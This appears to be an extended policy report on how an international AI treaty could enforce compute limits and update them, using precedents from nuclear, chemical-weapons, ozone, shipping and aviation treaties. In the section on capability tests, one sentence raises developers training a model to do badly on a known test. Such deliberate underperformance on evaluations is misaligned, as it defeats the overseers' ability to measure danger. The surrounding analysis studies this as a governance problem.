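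The vetoed proposal also shows that the snapback clause restored the sanctions without guaranteeing that anyone would monitor them. Before vetoing the panel of experts, Russia and China had rejected eight candidates to serve on it, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Members also could not agree on appointments, so the Council's sanctions committee had no chair and could do no work. As with the WTO's appeal judges, governments could block appointments even when they could not block the outcome.

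Even an automatic penalty needs someone to decide whether its conditions have been met. Russia and China deny that the sanctions on Iran returned. In a debate in March 2026, they argued that the European governments had lost the right to use the snapback clause through their own violations, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Britain, France and the US answered that the process was complete. In 2020, the US had tried to use the clause after leaving the agreement, but the attempt failed after most Council members replied that the US was no longer a participant.

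Iran has not restored access since the sanctions returned. In October 2026, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the Security Council that his inspectors could work only at the Bushehr power plant (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). They could not verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. This is weak evidence about sanctions alone, because Iran was also under military attack, and its ambassador said the strikes had made safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible".

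### An inspection that is hard to stop

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, an inspection to establish whether a member has broken the rules goes ahead unless the convention's Executive Council votes to stop it. Any member can request this kind of inspection, called a challenge inspection, anywhere on another member's territory. The 41-member Council then has 12 hours to block it, which requires three quarters of all its members to agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. The member that requested the inspection and the member to be inspected cannot vote.

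It takes 31 of the council's 41 members, three quarters rounded up, to block the inspection, so it goes ahead if at least 11 support it, abstain or fail to answer in time. If both parties to the dispute sit on the council, nine of the others are enough. If neither does, and each member independently has a 60 per cent chance of opposing the inspection, it would go ahead 97 per cent of the time. If a majority had to approve it, as in MIRI's September draft, that would fall to 10 per cent.

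Yet no state has requested a challenge inspection. The US has repeatedly accused Russia of keeping an illegal chemical weapons programme but has not asked for an inspection. After the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in England in 2018, Britain asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, to identify the nerve agent, but did not ask it to inspect a Russian laboratory.

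Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection. An accuser might have to reveal how its spies located a site. If inspectors found nothing, the accused state would claim innocence and could request an inspection of its own in return. The host may keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, which gives it time to prepare, and it can cover sensitive equipment when they enter. Many chemical plants can switch between legal and illegal work, so even a guilty state might pass.

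Some of these obstacles would be smaller for AI. Four and a half days is enough time to clean a laboratory but not to remove a large data centre, and under MIRI's drafts a large undeclared chip cluster is itself a violation. The risk of exposing spies and provoking a counter-inspection would remain, and it would be greatest for the US and China because each has many secret sites to protect. If some inspections were routine, or the body's own staff could start them, those inspections would not require a government to decide to accuse a rival.

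### Suspending Syria and voting out Russia

The OPCW's members have voted to act against Syria even though Russia protected it on the Security Council. After chemical attacks in Syria, a joint UN-OPCW team identified those responsible until Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in November 2017. In June 2018, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. Its investigators concluded in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks with sarin and chlorine in 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and production sites, but Syria did not comply.

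On 21 April 2021, the members suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. The convention requires two thirds of members present and voting, so 68 of the 102 votes cast would have been enough. Syria lost its vote and could no longer hold office or sit on the Executive Council. It kept all its obligations, including the duty to admit inspectors.

Russia could not veto any of this, but the penalty was mild. Large gaps remained in Syria's declaration, and inspectors gained much better access only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Russia could have vetoed stronger measures at the UN Security Council. The OPCW can recommend collective measures to its members and take grave cases to the Security Council. The dispute article in MIRI's September draft follows this model, according to MIRI's annotations on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone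 Dies website. The annotations add that the draft's council could also take cases to the UN, where the US or China could block any sanctions against itself.

In November 2023, members also used a vote against Russia itself, which failed to win re-election to the Executive Council. They could vote for another country without having to prove a violation or overcome a veto. Russia remained a member but lost influence over later decisions. Members could not use this method against the US or China in a body that gave both countries permanent seats.

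### Kyoto's double majority and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol, which limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012, gave enforcement to a branch of ten members who served as individuals rather than as government representatives. If they could not reach consensus, a decision needed the support of three quarters of the members present and voting, including a majority of those from industrialised countries and a majority of those from developing countries.

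With all ten members present, a decision needed eight votes, so any three members could block it. It also needed a majority of the members from industrialised countries, so if there were four of them, two could block it. The rule reassured industrialised countries and the other countries that neither group could punish the other alone.

In April 2008, the branch found that Greece's system for counting emissions fell short and suspended Greece from emissions trading. Greece improved the system and regained its trading rights in November. The process was quick, and the penalty took away something Greece wanted, but Greece was a small country with a problem it could fix.

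Canada was a harder case. It had promised to cut emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but they rose. A country that missed its target by 100 million tonnes was supposed to lose 130 million from its allowance for the next period. But countries were still negotiating those allowances, and a country could avoid the deduction by refusing to accept a new allowance. Canada's environment minister estimated the cost of compliance at 14 billion Canadian dollars. In December 2011, Canada gave a year's notice that it was withdrawing, and it left 16 days before the first period ended. The branch never ruled on whether Canada had met its target.

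A double majority might appeal to the drafters of an AI treaty. It would require support from most countries with leading developers and from most countries without them. If only the US and China belonged to the first group, each would have a veto, because a majority of two countries is both of them.

### What could a vote achieve against the US or China?

Voting rules can help a body most when it is deciding whether a member has broken the rules. The IAEA's board has twice found Iran in breach by majority vote, and Iran's refusal to cooperate was enough for the board to do so without proof of a weapon. An AI treaty could likewise make it a violation to refuse entry to inspectors. If the US or China then kept inspectors out of a suspected data centre, the body would have grounds to find a breach even without knowing what was inside.

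A treaty can also make penalties easier to impose by having them take effect unless the council votes against them. Suppose members may buy advanced chips from one another as long as they comply. China notifies the council that the US has exceeded the training limit, and trade in chips with the US must stop after 30 days unless the council votes to continue it. If the council used Resolution 2231's rule, China could veto the continuation and so impose the penalty alone, even without good evidence, and the US could do the same to China.

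The permanent members accepted such a clause in 2015 because it applied to Iran, which had no veto. They are less likely to accept one that applies to themselves. A safer clause would start the 30 days only after an independent panel or a majority of the council had found a breach. This would protect an innocent state from a rival's accusation, but a government that expected to lose the vote would still refuse to join.

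States would not need the Security Council's approval to stop selling chips, but it would be harder to make the embargo effective. Belfield points out that very few companies operate at many steps of the chip supply chain, whereas each of the goods on the main nuclear export-control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. That concentration makes a chip embargo easier to organise than a nuclear one, but most of the key companies are in the US or in countries that depend on it for their defence. They could put pressure on China, though China already faces American export controls and so has less to lose. They could put very little pressure on the US. No voting rule corrects that imbalance, and a stricter one could give the target a reason to leave.

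Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official, is more hopeful. He accepts that neither the US nor China shows much interest in opening its laboratories to an international body, but points out that a nuclear agency also looked impossible in 1953, and that the IAEA existed four years later because Washington and Moscow both came to prefer mutual visibility. The precedent supports his proposal for a small UN unit to test models that companies submit voluntarily. It is weaker support for compulsory enforcement, since the two superpowers never had to accept the inspections that the IAEA later imposed on other states.

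### Findings without sanctions

The usual reply is that a finding matters even when no penalty follows, because other states can act on it. In September 2025, for example, France justified the return of sanctions partly by citing IAEA reports as evidence that Iran had exceeded every limit. Treaty law also allows some responses to a breach without a vote on sanctions. Under the Vienna Convention, a state specially affected by a serious breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.

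A credible finding against an American or Chinese AI developer could influence governments that buy its models, countries that host its data centres, and investors. A finding that the developer had complied could also reassure people. Grossi told the Security Council that the IAEA had drawn conclusions about nuclear material in 179 states in the previous year. Those conclusions let governments plan on the assumption that their neighbours are not secretly preparing to build a bomb.

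These benefits depend on whether other states trust the finding. Votes on Iran have produced large majorities, but Russia and China describe the latest referral as political, and between 8 and 12 board members have abstained in each vote since June 2025. A finding can also reduce what inspectors can see. After the board passed another critical resolution in November 2025, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

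If the body found that one of the two leading AI countries, China or the US, was training a forbidden model, the finding could also prompt the other to train one. The other country would already have the chips and engineers, and with no sanction expected, it might see little reason to wait. By contrast, most governments that learn of a secret nuclear programme cannot quickly start one of their own.

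## How can technical limits be updated without renegotiating the treaty?

A compute threshold weakens each year because better training methods let developers build more capable models without exceeding it. Negotiators of older treaties on chemicals, ships and aircraft faced a similar problem, and they let members change certain technical rules without ratifying each change.

### Adjusting the ozone limits

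The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits how much of certain chemicals its parties may produce and consume. Under Article 2(9), the parties can adjust the size and timing of the cuts. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. If the parties cannot reach consensus, two thirds of those present and voting can adopt the change, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the UN formally notifies them.

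The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments adopted at seven meetings of the parties, from the second to the thirtieth. The parties acted by consensus each time, but an objector knows that the others could outvote it.

In September 2007 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) about ten years sooner than planned. Industry had adopted these chemicals as a temporary substitute for more harmful ones. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007) records that China pointed to a lack of alternative technologies and to the economic cost, and that Colombia said developing countries would need adequate funding. The new dates became binding on both countries in May 2008 without either having to ratify them.

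Adjustments can also loosen a limit. In 2018 the parties allowed some continued use of HCFCs in older fire-fighting equipment, rocket engine manufacturing and the treatment of burns. They adopted the change on 9 November, and it was due to take effect on 21 June 2019, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018).

Adding a new chemical to the Protocol requires an amendment rather than an adjustment, and an amendment binds only the parties that ratify it. The parties needed one to cover hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. They agreed on it in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, after seven years of negotiations (ECOLEX, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 2016). The amendment required twenty ratifications and came into force on 1 January 2019 (text reprinted in Foreign,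 Commonwealth and Development Office, *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, 2024).

In August 2026, Madagascar became the 174th country to ratify the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol (International Institute of Refrigeration, *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change*, 2026). The Protocol has 198 parties, so about two dozen still had no duty to cut HFCs nearly ten years after the amendment's adoption. Earlier amendments were also ratified slowly. By September 2007, only 132 of the then 191 parties had ratified the 1999 Beijing Amendment.

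### Ships: silence as consent

The *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (SOLAS, 1974) treats governments' silence as acceptance of amendments to most of its technical annex, a procedure called tacit acceptance. Its 1960 predecessor required two thirds of governments to accept each amendment expressly, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 came into force.

Two thirds of the governments present and voting in the Maritime Safety Committee can adopt a change to the annex. Governments then have two years to object, unless the committee sets a different period of at least one year by a two-thirds vote. Objections block the change if they come from more than a third of governments, or from governments whose merchant fleets together make up at least half of the world's tonnage, according to the treaty text on i-law, a maritime law database. Otherwise, six months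 after the objection period ends, the change comes into force for every government that did not object.

Changes to the convention's articles, or to the general rules in Chapter I of its annex, bind only governments that accept them. South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* reprints this clause.

### Aircraft: declaring a difference

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, makes it harder for objecting states to block a rule but easier for a single state to depart from one. Two thirds of the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can adopt a new standard. It takes effect within three months, or after a longer period that the Council sets, unless a majority of all member states disapprove. A state that does not follow a standard must notify ICAO of the difference, and has 60 days to do so when the Council amends a standard.

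In March 2022, for example, the Council adopted new rules on electronic pilot licences and other safety matters. Most would apply from 3 November, according to Kenya's aviation authority (KCAA, 2022).

Changes to the Chicago Convention's main text take much longer. Two 2016 protocols that add seats to the Council and a technical commission each needed 128 ratifications. They reached that number about a decade later, when Ecuador ratified them, according to ATC News' *International community enhances governance of global aviation*.

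### Adding Novichok to the chemical weapons list

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that a state makes or keeps for use as a weapon, whether or not the treaty lists it. Its schedules list the chemicals that states must declare and inspectors must check. Novichok nerve agents were not on the schedules in March 2018, when attackers used one against Sergei Skripal in England.

Any member can propose a change to the schedules. The Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it recommends the change and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. If a member objects, the proposal goes to the next conference of all members, where a two-thirds majority can adopt it if consensus fails. Changes normally bind every member 180 days after the organisation's director-general announces their approval.

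On 16 October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to the list. The Council recommended their proposal 90 days later, on 14 January 2019. Russia, whose own proposal the Council had declined to recommend, then objected. After Russia removed some entries from its proposal, the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, and the changes came into force on 7 June 2020. Without Russia's objection, the original proposal could have taken effect in about October 2019, so the objection delayed the listing by roughly eight months but did not prevent it.

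That is encouraging for an AI treaty, but limits on Novichok agents were easier to agree on than limits on computing power would be, because the agents have almost no peaceful use and governments were not giving up a valuable industry. HFCs are a closer comparison in this respect, because they were used in air conditioners and refrigerators all over the world.

The table compares how long each procedure took. Where no exact date is given for a proposal, the table shows the latest date the rules allowed.

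| Change | Proposed | Adopted | In force | Total time | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster HCFC phase-out | By March 2007 | September 2007 | May 2008 | About 14 months | All parties |
| HCFC exemptions | By May 2018 | November 2018 | June 2019 | At least 13 months | All parties |
| Kigali Amendment | 2009 | October 2016 | January 2019 | More than nine years | Parties that ratify |
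| SOLAS rules on life-saving equipment | By November 2013 | May 2014 | January 2016 | At least 25 months | All except objectors |
| ICAO electronic licences | Before the Council's vote | March 2022 | November 2022 | Eight months from adoption | All, unless they declare a difference |
| Novichok listing | October 2018 | November 2019 | June 2020 | Nearly 20 months | All parties |

Even the quick procedures would be slow for AI. If training became three times as efficient each year, a fixed compute limit would weaken about sixfold in the 20 months that the Novichok change took.

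The waiting periods in these treaties give factories and shipyards time to adapt. SOLAS also normally applies new structural rules only to ships whose construction begins after the rules take effect. An AI treaty that copied these provisions would give developers a reason to rush to start training runs before a lower limit took effect. In six months, Varda's data centre could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for three runs at the old limit of 10²⁵. The treaty could prevent this by banning new runs above the proposed limit while members considered it. But then any member could interrupt its rivals' work just by making a proposal, so the ban should start only when, say, a third of members support the proposal.

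### What belongs in an annex?

A treaty should put rules that will go out of date in a technical annex and keep those that states would refuse to let a later majority decide in the main text. The table divides the rules of an AI treaty this way.

| Rule | Where it fits | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The ban on dangerous training | Main text | States join in order to accept this duty |
| Organs, votes and the procedure for changing the annex | Main text | A majority could otherwise give itself more power |
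| Penalties, inspection rights and withdrawal | Main text | These determine what a state risks by joining |
| Training limits in FLOP and the method of counting them | Annex | Training methods and chips change |
| The size of cluster that needs monitoring | Annex | Smaller clusters become more capable |
| Required safety tests and pass marks | Annex | Developers and evaluators outgrow old tests |
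| Categories of forbidden research | Annex, with a higher vote | The list needs updating, but additions restrict new activities |

Different parts of an annex can have different procedures for making changes. In the Chemical Weapons Convention, members can change the annex's detailed rules on challenge inspections only through the harder amendment procedure. This stops a majority from using a technical update to expand or weaken inspection rights.

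The Montreal Protocol uses adjustments to change how strict an existing limit is and amendments to extend what the treaty covers. Under that approach, lowering a training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP would be an adjustment, while a first limit on the computation used to run models would need an amendment. A change to the method of counting FLOP is harder to classify because it can tighten the limit without changing the number, as in the dispute over Varda's post-training. Changing the counting method should therefore require the same vote as changing the number.

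Governments will also argue about whether a proposal is technical enough for the simpler procedure. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this dispute for its schedules of chemicals by requiring all changes to them to use that procedure. An AI treaty could do the same for a named list of thresholds.

A broad ban in the main text would cover some of the gaps that appear while members update the annex. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so using Novichok as one was illegal even before members agreed in 2019 to add it to that convention's annex. But inspectors can identify a chemical in a laboratory, and a treaty can list the purposes that make it illegal. Nobody has a comparably reliable way to tell from a training run whether the model will be dangerous, so a ban on "dangerous" AI would leave much more to a tribunal's judgment.

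### The 2023 draft treaty on a compute cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft treaty meant to combine a broad ban with numerical limits. Article II prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence however much computation they use. It also bans systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP and requires states to regulate those above a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's drafts would leave unmonitored, could reach the Danger Threshold in about 17 hours.

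Because dangerous systems will need less computation over time, Article III, on threshold revisions, requires the parties to meet in Geneva one year after the treaty comes into force, and at least once a year after that, to review the Moratorium Threshold. But it does not give the meeting the power to change the threshold, and it contains no voting rule, waiting period or provision for disagreement between the parties. Article X also provides for a yearly conference, possibly the same one, which can "discuss possible changes" to both thresholds.

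Article VI would let a future international agency adjust both thresholds, but it obliges states only to negotiate in good faith to create one. The draft does not specify who would run the agency or how it would vote. Until the agency existed, lowering the limit would probably require an ordinary amendment, because the numbers are in the main text and the draft has no amendment clause. A state could then keep the old figure by not ratifying the amendment.

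The agency would also have a conflict of interest, because it would research powerful AI and could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The draft does not require anyone else to check that evidence.

The definition of FLOP in Article I is already a problem because it counts only single-precision operations, which use 32-bit numbers. Developers now do much of their training with 16-bit or smaller numbers, so a company could argue that most of its work does not count towards the limit. The future agency could lower the threshold but has no stated power to correct the definition. If the threshold and the definition were both in an annex, members could update them together.

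### Limits that fall on a schedule

The Kigali Amendment shows how a treaty can tighten a limit without a new decision each time. Governments accept the whole series of limits when they ratify, and companies can see them years ahead. Most industrialised countries had to cut their HFC consumption to 90 per cent of a baseline in 2019 and 60 per cent in 2024. Their limit falls to 30 per cent in 2029 and reaches 15 per cent in 2036. Most developing countries start later and have until 2045 to reach 20 per cent.

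An AI treaty could similarly start with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and divide it by three each year. After three years, the cap would be about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. If training became three times as efficient each year, as the schedule assumes, the cap would still permit about the same capabilities as at the start. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, the cap would permit what would once have needed 37 times as much computation as the original cap allowed. That is a large error, but with a fixed cap the factor would be 1,000. If efficiency only doubled each year, the schedule would be stricter than intended.

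A schedule of automatic reductions also changes who benefits from deadlock. Varda can keep a fixed limit in place by objecting to any change, but it would have to persuade other countries to block a scheduled reduction. The schedule could help countries that want strict limits more than a better voting rule would.

The schedule needs a floor, however. A cap that fell threefold a year from 10²⁴ FLOP would reach 10²¹ in a little over six years and affect ordinary university research. The schedule also needs a procedure for revising it if its assumptions prove wrong. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, for example, originally planned to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons by 1998, but through later adjustments industrialised countries agreed to stop using them almost entirely by 1996.

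### Limits tied to tests

A capability test could measure the danger more directly than a FLOP threshold. A treaty might, for example, ban any model that helps non-experts make a biological weapon, however little computation its training required, so efficiency gains would not weaken the limit.

Developers can measure a model's capabilities only once they have trained at least part of it. By then a dangerous model may already exist, and someone may have copied it. Developers also have reasons to test carelessly or to train a model to do badly on a known test. A compute limit is cruder, but a developer can calculate before starting a training run whether it will exceed the limit.

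A treaty could use test results to adjust the compute limit. Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and a legal model trained with 6 × 10²³ FLOP shows dangerous capabilities in a test. The treaty could automatically lower the cap to a tenth of the compute used to train that model, or 6 × 10²² FLOP, unless members voted against it within 30 days. This would stop others from making similar models, although the first would already exist. Members would still need a way to replace the test, and countries with leading developers would have a reason to insist on a test that is hard to trigger.

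### Letting experts set the number

A technical body could update limits faster than an assembly, and its staff could know more about training efficiency than most diplomats. Scholefield and colleagues' treaty would give safety institutes the power to update the limits. MIRI's November draft would give that power to a technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes.

None of the four older treaties goes that far. Adjustments to the ozone limits must be based on expert panels' assessments, but governments choose the limits. The ICAO Council and the maritime committee are also made up of states. This division makes sense because experts can estimate how dangerous a run of 10²³ FLOP might be, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger or lost business is acceptable.

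A compromise would put a formula in the treaty. If the formula held the permitted level of capability constant, and the experts found that efficiency had grown fourfold in a year, the cap would fall to a quarter of its previous level. The experts would have less discretion, and governments would know in advance how the experts would use it. But estimates of efficiency vary so much that the choice of estimation method could determine the cap.

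### Is a compute threshold really technical?

The main objection to all these methods is that changing a compute threshold also changes who has to obey it, so the decision is not purely technical. Suppose two members of a forty-state body have developers able to train above 10²⁵ FLOP, six have developers able to train above 10²⁴, and fifteen above 10²³. Each tenfold cut in the threshold would require more governments to regulate their own companies, when previously the rules had covered only companies in other countries. A government might reasonably say that it did not agree to this duty when it ratified the treaty.

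The ozone adjustments were political too, and governments accepted them partly because they received something in return. Developing countries got extra time to comply, as well as help from a fund that had received pledges of more than $2 billion by 2007. Industry could usually find substitutes for the restricted chemicals. Similar help might persuade many countries to accept lower AI limits. It would be less likely to persuade the United States and China, since money cannot replace a military advantage that either expects to gain from a more capable model.

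Drafters can reduce the risk a government takes in accepting majority votes by limiting the size of each change. If members could lower the threshold by no more than a factor of three each year, a hostile majority could not lower a 10²⁴ FLOP threshold below about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP within two years. A government could decide before joining whether it would accept a threshold that low. But if efficiency rose tenfold in a year, the permitted cut would be too small, and members would have to use an emergency update, such as the 30-day changes in MIRI's drafts, while they negotiated a larger one.

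Expiry dates offer another kind of protection, but what replaces the expired limit matters more than the date. If a new limit lapses after two years and the old, weaker limit returns, opponents only have to block its renewal. The WTO's ban on duties on electronic transmissions ended this way. If the limit instead moves to a lower figure set in the original schedule, opponents have a reason to negotiate.

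Whether objections can block a change depends on how the treaty counts them. Applied to forty states, the SOLAS rule would let any fourteen governments block a change. Governments with half of the world's merchant tonnage can also block one, which works in shipping because no country has that much. If an AI treaty used the share of advanced chips instead, a country with more than half of them could block any change alone. The Montreal Protocol once had a similar weighting. Its original text, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, required the two-thirds majority for an adjustment to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. An amendment later replaced this condition with separate majorities of developing countries and other countries.

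An AI treaty could likewise require majorities of both AI-producing and other states. Suppose eight of the forty members count as producers and everyone votes. A change would need at least 27 votes, including at least five producers and 17 of the other 32 members. Any four producers could block it, but no single one could. The condition for the other members would make no difference, because 27 votes would include at least 19 of them even if all eight producers voted in favour.

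This is the most promising of the protections for producers as a group, but it depends on who counts as a producer. If the group included only the United States and China, each would have a veto. Adding countries that make essential chip equipment or host large data centres, such as the Netherlands and Japan, would mean that either power could be outvoted, but the United States and China might refuse to join on those terms.

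### When one state opts out

A right to opt out would make it easier to persuade those two governments to join. In aviation, countries can opt out of some standards because other countries can respond. Under the Chicago Convention, states must recognise one another's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates if these meet the minimum standards. If a country's licences fall short, its pilots may be unable to fly abroad. Countries cannot opt out of ICAO's rules of the air over the high seas, where no country can turn an aircraft away.

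A training limit is much more vulnerable to exceptions. If 39 members lower their cap to 10²³ FLOP and Varda keeps its cap at 10²⁴, developers can still legally train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP in Varda. Companies might move their chips and researchers there, and people elsewhere could use or steal the finished model. The other members would gain some security from their lower limit, but it would also put them at a disadvantage.

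A right to opt out of new limits would restore much of the power of a veto. If each of forty members had a 5 per cent chance of opting out, all forty would accept a new limit no more often than under a consensus rule where each had the same chance of objecting. An exemption for a country with no large data centres might matter little, but one for the United States or China could defeat the purpose of the limit.

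Trade restrictions could make opting out less attractive. Under the Kigali Amendment, parties must stop trading HFCs with countries outside the arrangement from 2033. This rule required seventy parties to ratify the amendment, and they have. An AI treaty could stop chip sales to a member as soon as that member rejected a lower limit. But this would be a weak threat against a country that already had enough chips or could make its own.

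Opting out does less damage when a rule mainly concerns paperwork. A member could use a different reporting form or accept a different laboratory's test results without letting anyone train a larger model. A treaty would do better to bind every member to the training limit itself and allow a dissatisfied government to leave only under the withdrawal clause. MIRI's drafts require a departing state to give up its large chip clusters first, which would be a far greater sacrifice than declaring a difference.

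## How do a body's rules and powers change without a formal amendment?

A treaty's effect can change while its text stays the same. Judges and governments may reinterpret its wording, a court may find that it implies powers it does not list, or a political organ may give its staff new work. These informal changes matter most in a body whose rules are hard to amend, because members who want change have few other ways to get it.

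### New readings of old words

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must consider any later agreement between the parties about its meaning. They must also consider "subsequent practice", which is conduct in applying the treaty that shows the parties agree on what it means. A majority's conduct does not establish that agreement if the other parties object.

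Subsequent practice changed a voting rule of the UN Security Council. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members for important Council decisions. Read literally, this would let a permanent member block a resolution by abstaining. But from the UN's early years, the Council treated resolutions as adopted even when a permanent member abstained. South Africa challenged this practice in a case about Namibia, and in 1971 the ICJ upheld it because UN members had generally accepted it.

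A word can also come to cover things that did not exist when the drafters chose it. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica the right to navigate Nicaragua's San Juan river for purposes of "commerce". Nicaragua argued that this meant only trade in goods, but in 2009 the ICJ ruled that it also covered carrying tourists. When parties use a general term in a treaty meant to last indefinitely, the court presumes that they expected its meaning to evolve.

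The wording of an AI treaty affects how far its rules can change through interpretation. A general term such as "AI development" could be interpreted to cover new techniques, but a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could not be interpreted as 10²³. "Training" falls between the two, since it is a general word with a fairly specific technical meaning.

The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018) address where treaty interpretation ends and amendment begins. The commission, a UN body of legal experts, presumes that parties intend their later agreements and practice to interpret a treaty, not to amend it, and says that states and courts have not generally recognised amendment by practice. It also says that a state's silence about an expert body's opinion does not by itself count as acceptance. The UN General Assembly welcomed the conclusions,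 but they are non-binding guidance.

Suppose the AI body's technical panel publishes a paper that counts post-training towards the limit. Varda could ignore the paper without accepting it. But if every member, including Varda, then reported post-training in its yearly declarations for ten years, a tribunal could reasonably find that they had agreed that the limit covers post-training. A cautious government that disagreed would therefore object early and in writing.

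### Powers that a treaty implies

In its Reparation opinion of 1949, the ICJ found that the UN could bring a compensation claim against a state, although its Charter did not say whether it could. The UN wanted to claim compensation after gunmen in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, its mediator in Palestine, in September 1948. The ICJ reasoned that members had given the UN duties that required it to send people to dangerous places, and that those people could not work properly unless the UN could protect them. The power to bring claims on their behalf therefore arose "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties".

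The judges held unanimously that the UN could claim for its own losses, but only by 11 votes to 4 that it could claim for the harm to the victim. Judge Green Hackworth dissented on the second point because he thought an organisation could have an implied power only if it needed that power to use one the treaty expressly granted. The majority inferred powers from the organisation's duties, which are usually much broader than its express powers.

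The two tests could give an AI body very different powers. If its treaty required it to "prevent the development of dangerous AI", the majority's test might let it inspect chip factories, even if the treaty never mentioned that power. Under Hackworth's test, the body would first have to show that it could not carry out its listed inspections of data centres without visiting the factories. States that want a narrow mandate should therefore word the treaty's aims as carefully as its list of powers.

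The ICJ has applied the doctrine of implied powers broadly, but within limits. In 1962, it accepted that the UN could charge members for peacekeeping forces, which the Charter does not mention. France and the Soviet Union still refused to pay. In 1996, the court declined to answer the World Health Organization's question about whether using nuclear weapons was legal, because the WHO's work concerned the weapons' effects on health, not their legality. The WHO's assembly had followed its voting rules, but the court held that this did not give it the power to ask the question.

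*The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties* (Orakhelashvili, 2020) relies on that last principle to challenge the OPCW's vote to identify users of chemical weapons.

### The chemical weapons vote of June 2018

The joint UN-OPCW team that identified users of chemical weapons in Syria had closed after Russia vetoed its renewal. On 30 May 2018, eleven countries asked the OPCW for a special session of its Conference, in which every member has a vote. The session opened on 26 June, and the next day the members gave the OPCW's own staff the task of identifying perpetrators.

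According to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018), 152 states took part. They had to vote even on the agenda, which passed by 98 to 9. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment to the draft decision, and none received more than 23 votes. The decision passed by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. The rules required two thirds of those voting for or against, so the decision received 11 votes more than the 71 it needed, although its supporters made up only 42 per cent of the 193 members.

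A formal amendment would have failed, because Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires support from a majority of all members (97 at the time) and no votes against. The 24 opponents were too few to stop the decision, but any one of them could have blocked an amendment.

OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, limited the new task. In Syria, the staff were to identify perpetrators only if OPCW investigators had already found that chemical weapons had been used, or probably used, and the joint team had not reported on the case. In other countries, the director-general could help identify perpetrators if a government investigating an attack on its own territory asked for help.

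The decision cited as its legal basis the Conference's powers to make decisions on any matter within the convention's scope and to review compliance, along with the Secretariat's duties to carry out verification and to report doubts about compliance. It also cited a paragraph in the convention's verification annex that requires investigators of an alleged attack to report any information they collect that might help identify the origin of the weapons. The decision used very similar language to describe the new task.

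Russia's delegate, Kalamanov (2018), rejected this basis in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*, arguing that no OPCW organ had a mandate to assign blame and that only an amendment could create one. He said that states could not acquire obligations they had not undertaken when they joined, and that attribution belonged to the UN Security Council as part of its power to coerce states. Syria's ambassador, Al-Sabbagh (2018), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Bassam Al-Sabbagh*, also said that the decision had no basis in the convention and called it politicised. Ecuador made a milder objection, that members should reach consensus on any decision that might imply an amendment.

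### Did the members exceed their powers?

Orakhelashvili thinks they did. He argues that verification concerns whether a state has told the truth about its weapons, whereas attribution concerns what it did in a particular conflict. He also argues that the convention gives the Secretariat a modest, technical role and sends disputes about compliance to the political organs, while the decision sent them back to the staff. Finally, the staff could not compel Syria to admit them. When the Security Council set up the earlier joint team, it ordered Syria to give the team access to places, people and materials, but the OPCW's members had no power to issue such an order.

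The first argument is too strong, because the verification annex already covers investigations of use and requires inspectors to report evidence of origin. A clause that Orakhelashvili himself quotes counts against the second, because it lets the Conference delegate functions to the Secretariat. He also accepts that identifying those responsible is not in itself an enforcement action reserved for the Security Council. The claim about access is correct, but it shows that the new team would be weaker than the old one, not that the members could not create it.

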